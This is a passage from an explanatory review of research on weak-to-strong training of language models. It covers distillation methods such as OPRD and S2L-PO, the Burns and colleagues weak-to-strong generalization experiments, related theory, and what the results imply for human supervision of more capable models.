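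The balance between the two kinds of update also matters. When OPRD amplified only updates that agreed with the shift, students improved quickly, then wrote longer and longer answers and got worse. When it amplified only opposing updates, students' scores fell almost to zero. The standard version amplifies agreeing updates from the start and gradually phases in amplification of opposing ones.

### S2L-PO lets the weaker model explore

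*Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents S2L-PO, a method in which a smaller model writes the attempts at the start of a larger model's reinforcement learning. The smaller model's share of the attempts then falls steadily, and from halfway through training the larger model writes them all.

The method depends on varied attempts, because if all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Smaller models seem to try a wider range of approaches. A 4B model solved fewer AIME problems than an 8B model when each had one attempt per problem, but more when each had at least 32.

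This is the closest reinforcement learning test of RISE's claim that a stronger model learns more from a weaker model's attempts than from its own. An 8B student scored 15.0 on the 2024 AIME after ordinary GRPO and 23.8 when a 1.7B model wrote the early attempts. When the researchers filtered the small model's attempts until they were no more varied than the student's, the score fell to 14.7. This suggests that the small model's attempts helped because they were more varied, not because a weaker model's reasoning is easier to learn from. When the small model wrote the attempts throughout training, the student improved quickly at first but later got worse.

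The students' scores were low overall, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 8B student solved 61.5% of a set of MATH problems after S2L-PO, while in Ren, Wang and colleagues' experiment the untrained 8B base model from the same family solved 76.8%.

### All the methods on the same tasks

Park and colleagues compared these methods by transferring from a 4B model to an 8B student. They used the 2024 AIME and two sets of 200 puzzles: Knights & Knaves, where the solver works out who is lying, and String Manipulation, where the solver applies rules to text.

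| | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B source** | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| **8B student, untrained** | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| **Direct-OPD** | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| **GRPO** | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| **On-policy distillation** | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| **W2SR, correct solutions only** | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 | 48.6 |
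| **W2S-OPD** | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| **S2L-PO** | 60.5 | 63.4 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| **OPRD** | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

OPRD did best on every task. An eighth method, in which the student read one of the weak model's correct solutions while scoring its own, averaged only 21.7.

The scores for trained students are averages over five checkpoints, taken every 30 updates, so they depend on how fast a student learns as well as on its final result. A student that scored 60 at every checkpoint would average 60, while one that climbed steadily from 20 to 70 would average 45 despite finishing higher.

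Park and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves and changed some of them. For S2L-PO, they used the 4B model after its reinforcement learning to write the early attempts, although Xu and colleagues recommend an untrained model because its attempts are more varied. They did one training run per method on each task. They measured the chance variation from sampling new answers, and it was far smaller than OPRD's lead, but they did not measure the variation between training runs.

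In the table, Direct-OPD does worse than plain on-policy distillation and never reaches the source's level. But *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also transferred from a 4B model to Qwen3 students, reports that Direct-OPD beat on-policy distillation over seven mathematics tests, by 2.9 points for an 8B student, 1.4 for a 14B student and 4.7 for a 30B student. Direct-OPD also did better in all three programming comparisons. Hou and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

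One possible explanation is the size of the shift. Hou and colleagues' weak model had 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, while Park and colleagues' had 75 or 105, which probably changed it much less. Direct-OPD is sensitive to the size of the shift. With the starting value of α that Park and colleagues used, the ideal student would add only 40% of the shift, whereas W2S-OPD added all of it and OPRD uses only its direction. Hou and colleagues also reported each student's best checkpoint on the 2024 AIME instead of an average over training.

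OPRD's lead also depends on the task and the student. On four mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.9 with OPRD and 39.4 with GRPO. The base version of the student, which has no thinking mode to bring out, scored 24.3 and 20.9 respectively. In programming, OPRD's lead over on-policy distillation was only 1.7 points.

### Unwanted habits in the shift

The shift includes everything that reinforcement learning changes in the weak model, not just its ability to solve problems. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the weak model's answers became much shorter early in training. When Park and colleagues measured the shift from the untrained model, OPRD levelled off at 52.5%, below ordinary GRPO. When they measured it from update 30, after the answers had become shorter, OPRD reached 89.5%.

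Hou and colleagues use a checkpoint from the middle of the weak model's training to find unreliable parts of the shift. Training may raise a token's probability steadily, or raise it a lot and later reverse half of the increase, and the total shift can be the same in both cases. Their method ignores the shift at positions where the early and late changes point in opposite directions, and elsewhere gives it more weight the better the two changes agree. It beat Direct-OPD by 1.6 to 2.2 points on mathematics. An 8B student lost 4.9 points when they assigned the weights to positions at random.

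Style is a problem for ordinary on-policy distillation as well. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) finds that sources and students differ more in style than in mathematics. Its method therefore bases the strength of each update on how the student has changed, and uses the source only to choose which changes to keep. Park and colleagues compared the wording, punctuation and sentence structure of their students' answers. By the end of training, the student that copied the 4B model wrote more like that model, while the OPRD student wrote more like an 8B model trained only by reinforcement learning.

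### From a stronger model to a weaker one

Park and colleagues also tested transfer in the usual direction, from an 8B model to much smaller students. The scores are again averages over five checkpoints.

| | 8B to 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 8B to 0.6B, Knights & Knaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | 52.3 | 64.5 |
| **Student, untrained** | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| **GRPO** | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| **On-policy distillation** | 29.8 | 20.2 |
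| **OPRD** | 33.6 | 49.4 |

The 1.7B student's score nearly tripled with on-policy distillation, whereas in Ren, Wang and colleagues' experiment, a 1.7B student gained nothing on AIME from a 32B model's long solutions. The students and sources differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a small student can learn from a much stronger model if it doesn't have to reproduce that model's text. Distillation was less successful on Knights & Knaves, where the 0.6B student's score collapsed partway through training before recovering. With OPRD, the same student eventually outscored the 8B source.

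OPRD failed in another test, where the student was the base version of the 1.7B model. Most of its answers to Knights & Knaves problems were invalid, so all the attempts at a problem usually earned the same reward, which made both g and g̃ zero. OPRD, GRPO and a method that combines reinforcement learning with distillation all stayed below 20%, while plain on-policy distillation reached 40.5% because it doesn't need rewards. The property that stops OPRD from pulling a good student towards a weak model also stops it from helping a student that never succeeds. Park and colleagues suggest a short period of fine-tuning or distillation first, to get the student to start giving valid answers.

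### Whether direction still matters

The same two tasks appear in both directions, so we can compare how much each method added to the student's own reinforcement learning, in points:

| | On-policy distillation minus GRPO | OPRD minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024, 4B to 8B** | +0.3 | +20.3 |
| **AIME 2024, 8B to 1.7B** | +10.9 | +14.7 |
| **Knights & Knaves, 4B to 8B** | +0.8 | +19.1 |
| **Knights & Knaves, 8B to 0.6B** | −0.4 | +28.8 |

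OPRD helped in both directions. Its advantage was larger from weak to strong on AIME and from strong to weak on the puzzles, so the results don't suggest a general asymmetry like the one Qu and colleagues proposed. On AIME, the direction mattered more for distillation than for OPRD, where a student far below its source had more to gain from copying.

This makes sense given what each model contributes. In RISE, the student had to learn from another model's failed attempts, which could be unfamiliar or hard to follow. In OPRD, the student generates every attempt, the verifier determines which ones are rewarded, and the other model changes only the size of the updates. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this weak supervision also changes as the student improves, because it applies to the student's latest solutions rather than a fixed set of labels.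 So whether the student sometimes succeeds seems to matter more than which model is larger.

When Park and colleagues used different checkpoints of the same 4B model as sources, the later, more accurate ones generally helped the 8B student more, so this work doesn't show that a weaker source is better than a stronger one. But a source can be useful long before it is good at the task. One checkpoint solved only 29% of the Knights & Knaves problems and still helped the student reach about 88%.

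The experiments also leave the two-by-two table incomplete, because each student received the shift from only one size of source model. If a 14B model's shift helped the 8B student more than the 4B model's did, the weaker source's main advantage would be that it takes less compute to train.

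## What the asymmetry implies for weak-to-strong generalization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. This works as long as people can judge the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of code, which people could not reliably check for safety. People would then be the weak supervisors of a stronger student.

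RISE looks encouraging for human supervisors, because a stronger model learned more from a weaker model's attempts than from its own. But the training data in RISE included a message marking each failed attempt as wrong, followed by a correction. When human supervisors overlook a mistake, it enters the training data as a correct answer.

### Small models in place of people

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and first released their results in December 2023, studied the problem with a small model in the place of people. Each experiment has three steps:

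1. A small model trains on correct labels for half of the data and becomes the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, and a larger model trains on those labels, mistakes included.
3. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

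In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student built on a newer vision model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. Yuan and colleagues' Reasoning Gap Recovered is the same measure with reinforcement learning as the ceiling.

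The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | What the models predict | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| **22 language tasks** | A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a reply to a science question is right | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
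| **Chess puzzles** | The best next move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to about 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| **Reward modelling** | Which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The worst results were for reward modelling, the task closest to the way people supervise models today.

On the language tasks, a "confidence loss" helped a great deal. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

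target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which counts as 1 in the training target. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now favours the student's view. This method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also strengthens the student's confident mistakes, so it works only if the student is usually right when it is confident. The method depends on knowing roughly how often each label is correct, which is practical for yes-or-no questions but not for long answers.

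### How much the student copies

The students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have added about 15 points to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels.

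Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models. On yes-or-no tasks, though, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. A larger student is right more often whatever it trains on, so it will reject more of the supervisor's mistakes even if they are no harder for it to learn. Much of the difference between larger and smaller students may therefore be the student effect from the two-by-two table.

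### Mistakes that the student cannot fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct its supervisor without seeing any corrections. In its example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

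A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, mistakes included, but one that represents the meaning of the whole review can't do so as easily. Suppose a negative review contains the word "incredible", and the rule labels it positive. Many reviews with nearly the same meaning have the correct label, negative. To fit the wrong label, the student would have to treat similar reviews differently or get the others wrong too. Ignoring the mistake gives it fewer errors on its training labels overall.

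Lang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the student's error. For a student that always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, the limit is

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, and c measures how extensively paraphrases link the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, then for any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews, at least 40% of the mislabelled reviews are paraphrases of reviews in that group. The theorem requires this only for groups that the student's predictions can pick out. A higher c lowers the limit.

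They tested this on reviews from the film site IMDb, using the worst of five training runs:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor's error** | 11% | 33% |
| **Measured c** | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| **Upper limit on the student's error** | 5% | 37% |
| **Student's actual error** | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory distinguishes the two cases correctly, but this is one small task and the researchers could only approximate c.

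Burns and colleagues found the same dependence on the type of mistake when they kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed. When the supervisor used some of the student's own internal features, the student could imitate it perfectly and hardly improved on it. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, as "I think this is correct" or "incorrect". The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it.

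### One mistake, unmarked and marked

In the ping-pong problem from the RISE paper, the model treated "25% more" than 4 points as 4 points more, and answered 12 instead of 9. A learnable mistake like this can help or harm training, depending on the kind of data it appears in.

In ordinary weak supervision, the training data would present 12 as the correct answer to the problem. If the supervisor always makes this mistake, the student can learn the rule that "a certain percentage more" means "twice as many". Asked for the total when a player scores 6 points and then 50% more, it would answer 18 instead of 15. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the student has no wrong rule to learn, and the correct examples have more influence.

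In RISE, the answer 12 is followed by a message that it is wrong, then a solution that reaches 9. A student that sees the same mistake many times can learn the specific fix of calculating the percentage before adding it. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the student can still learn from the correct solutions, but the failed attempts add little.

| | The student can learn the pattern | The student can't learn the pattern |
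|---|---|---|
| **Mistake labelled as correct** | It repeats the mistake on new problems | It mostly ignores the mistake |
| **Mistake followed by its correction** | It learns how to repair the mistake | It learns mainly from the correct solution |

The second row assumes that training doesn't also teach the student to write the failed attempt, which the description of RISE leaves unclear.

In RISE, Qu and colleagues suspect that a stronger model can easily understand a weaker model's mistakes. If they are right, those mistakes are good training material once corrected, but they may also be the easiest to copy if left uncorrected. Understanding a mistake could help a student reject it, but plain fine-tuning on wrong labels doesn't reward the student for doing so. A strong student's success with a weak model's corrected mistakes is therefore no evidence that it will cope with uncorrected ones,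 including those of human supervisors.

Nobody has run the RISE exchange with the failed attempts labelled as correct. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that students improved even when they trained only on solutions with wrong answers. An unmarked mistake may do less harm in a long solution that also contains sound steps than in a one-word label.

### When fine-tuning makes the student worse

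*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) trained strong models on weak models' written answers and found much more copying. One experiment used weak models' answers to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, but the answers often got facts wrong. For example, one weak model said in pirate language that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when the actor was Paul Newman. After training on such answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but gave worse answers. Before training, it could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but afterward it only said that it would help.

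Their remedy uses the weak answers as examples rather than training targets. The strong model reads a few of them in its prompt, answers the remaining questions itself, and then trains on its own answers. The researchers compared this with two alternatives, using GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and Llama2-7B as the weak one. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 on 100 questions designed to test truthfulness.

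| Training data for GPT-4o-mini | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from GPT-3.5, itself trained on the weak answers** | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| **Each weak answer alongside one from the strong model** | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| **The strong model's new answers, with weak ones as examples** | 7.3 | 8.0 |

Training GPT-3.5 on math solutions from any of three weak models did not improve its performance in mathematics, and often made it much worse. It improved when it trained on solutions it had rewritten. The weak solutions came from Yang, Ma and Liu's work, where Llama2-70B also learned more from its own solutions than from those of much weaker models. So without corrections, a strong student can learn less from a weak source than from itself, which is the opposite of the RISE result.

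Somerstep and colleagues also object that Burns and colleagues compare the trained student with its supervisor rather than with the untrained student. That is true of the PGR, but the original work also compares some students with untrained models. In chess, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models without training.

The two groups reach different conclusions about fine-tuning because they make different assumptions. Lang and colleagues study a choice between a few labels, where a mislabeled example can be surrounded by correctly labeled ones. Somerstep and colleagues study outputs that vary continuously, and assume that both the supervisor and the untrained student are off target, so an average of the two is usually off target too. Written answers also give the student far more of the supervisor's habits to copy than a yes or no does.

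Copying a weaker model doesn't always damage a student's other abilities. After Yu and colleagues' 8B student copied the 4B mathematics specialist, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, and its score for following instructions fell only from 26.3 to 25.9.

### Models that make different mistakes

A supervisor has more to teach a student if it is right where the student is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. In its simplest form it is

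similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong answer each one chose.

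The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original work. The more similar the two models' mistakes were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. After they controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect of similarity may therefore come from the accuracy gap.

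That gap matters because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks and were, on average, more accurate than the untrained students:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Untrained student** | 75.1% |
| **Supervisor** | 79.2% |
| **Student trained on the supervisor's labels** | 82.5% |
| **Student trained on correct labels** | 86.3% |

The supervisors were weak only in size and potential, so some of the students' gain was ordinary learning from a more accurate model.

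Goel and colleagues tried to separate knowledge the student gained from its supervisor from elicitation of what it already knew. On questions where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time, which must come from its own knowledge. On questions where the supervisor was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% could be luck, because two training runs of the same model won't fail on exactly the same questions.

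Students often learn best from text that resembles their own, as described in earlier sections, but a supervisor can write such text and still make different mistakes from the student. Such supervisors may become harder to find as models improve, because among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

### What pre-training contributes

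A student can reject a wrong label only if it has learned something useful beforehand. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what it needs.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.01. The paper shows that such a student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, when the task is difficult and the number of examples is limited.

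Pre-training can start the student close enough for weak labels to help. If D is the student's distance from the correct answer, the pull of training towards that answer is at least

μD² − φD

where μ measures the pull that correct labels would have and φ limits the distortion from the supervisor's errors. This is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, training is certain to bring the student closer until it is within 0.2 of the correct answer, after which the supervisor's errors can stop further progress. The formula alone doesn't prove that the student overtakes its supervisor. A supervisor in the same region also has to be within φ/μ of the correct answer, because there the pull of its own labels is zero.

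Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of pre-training checkpoints from two language model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pre-training.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student has already narrowed the answer down to a small, s-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space. The supervisor only has to help it find the right direction within that part. This takes about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, the student needs about 1,000 examples, while training the supervisor on one type of difficult task would take about ten billion. This makes precise the idea that eliciting an ability takes much less supervision than teaching a new one.

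However, the proof requires an accurate supervisor, with errors no larger than about 1/√s, or 0.1 in this example, and those errors limit the student's guaranteed precision. Awano and Suzuki also prove that weak supervision preserves the student's other abilities, while standard fine-tuning on correct labels can damage related ones. But the standard method in their comparison also draws its examples from the whole space, so the advantage doesn't come from weaker labels alone.

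### Learning when to believe the supervisor

A weak supervisor would be far more useful if we could tell which of its labels were correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the supervisor's internal state at the end of that answer. The network learns from questions with known answers, then makes estimates for other questions without using their reference answers. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

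For mathematics, the network trained on MATH and then selected answers to harder problems. Those answers replaced the answer key in the student's reinforcement learning. The table compares the selected labels with the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and with the same number of correct labels. The supervisors had 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Test and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
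|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice, OLMo2-13B** | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| **Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B** | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| **AIME, Qwen3-8B** | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| **Chess, OLMo2-13B** | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| **Chess, Qwen3-14B** | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

With random weak labels, the PGR in the first row is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 83%. But the student started at 73.8, so it gained only 12% of what correct labels would have added. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's starting score, and by that measure the trusted labels recovered 96%.

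The supervisor's internal state contained information missing from its stated answers. When the researchers selected labels by the probability the supervisor gave its own answer, the same student reached only 75.1.

In chess, Qwen3-14B did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, partly because some moves marked wrong in the dataset were at least as good as the official solution. But when the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The selection favoured easier puzzles, although random puzzles of the same difficulty didn't help this student. Passing the supervision through a series of increasingly large models raised the student's score further, to 48.2.

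On AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 26.6 with trusted answers from a 1.7B model, 27.9 with those from a 4B model and 27.4 with its own. These differences are too small to rank the sources, especially since the score with correct labels varied from 27.4 to 28.7 across the three comparisons.

Trust functions reduce the need for correct labels but don't remove it, because they still require questions with known answers in the same format. They became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. They also evaluate only the final answer, not the individual steps.

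### What carries over to human supervisors

RISE used an answer key and corrections from GPT-3.5, and people may lack both when they supervise a more capable model. Mistral barely improved when it had to write its own corrections, and if the student is the most capable model available, there is no stronger model to write them.

Most of the other reasoning results also depend on a verifier, including the best ones from Yuan and colleagues and from Park and colleagues. These methods may work well for tasks where a program can check the result, no matter how capable the student becomes. They help much less with questions such as whether a plan is safe or an explanation is honest, where the supervisor's judgement is the only check.

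### Why a little correct supervision may be enough

The optimistic case is that a capable model has already learned most of what people want from it, so supervision only has to indicate the task. The chess results for Qwen3-14B strongly support this. Its supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, so most of the randomly chosen labels were probably wrong, yet the student reached 38.1%, almost as high as with correct labels. It scored zero without training, so the weak labels may have taught it little more than to reply with a move. Its ability to choose good moves must have come mainly from pre-training.

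Elicitation can also work for knowledge that a model never saw stated. Burns and colleagues chose vision models for the AlexNet experiment because these models had learned from images without labels, and the students still recovered about half of the performance gap.

People with limited time could also check a small sample carefully. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a standard formula to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from such a sample, at a chosen level of confidence. If 5% of 100 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the true error rate is below about 17% with 95% confidence. If 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, the limit falls to about 9%. This works only if the checkers can recognise the right answer.

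### Why unmarked mistakes may be harder to overcome

Human mistakes may be much easier for a model to copy than the mistakes in these experiments. Language models learn from a lot of human writing, so a very capable one could predict how a person would answer a question, including any mistakes. Burns and colleagues regard this as a major difference between their experiments and the real problem. They tested an extreme case by including the supervisor's opinion in every question, and the stronger model's advantage over the supervisor almost disappeared.

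Labelling only the cases that people can judge may not solve the problem either. In chess, student models trained on correct moves for easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as untrained models or slightly worse. But on the language tasks, large students often generalised well from easy examples, so the result probably depends on the subject.

AI models could also do the checking, but they may make the same mistakes as the student. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

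The optimistic evidence is strongest for short answers and familiar tasks, where the student's existing knowledge can outweigh wrong labels. For reward modelling, where the labels record people's preferences, the best method improved the results but left much of the gap open. All these experiments used models or simple rules as supervisors, so they can't show how easily a student would learn human mistakes. Burns and colleagues proposed testing this by having people label questions outside their expertise, or by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models.
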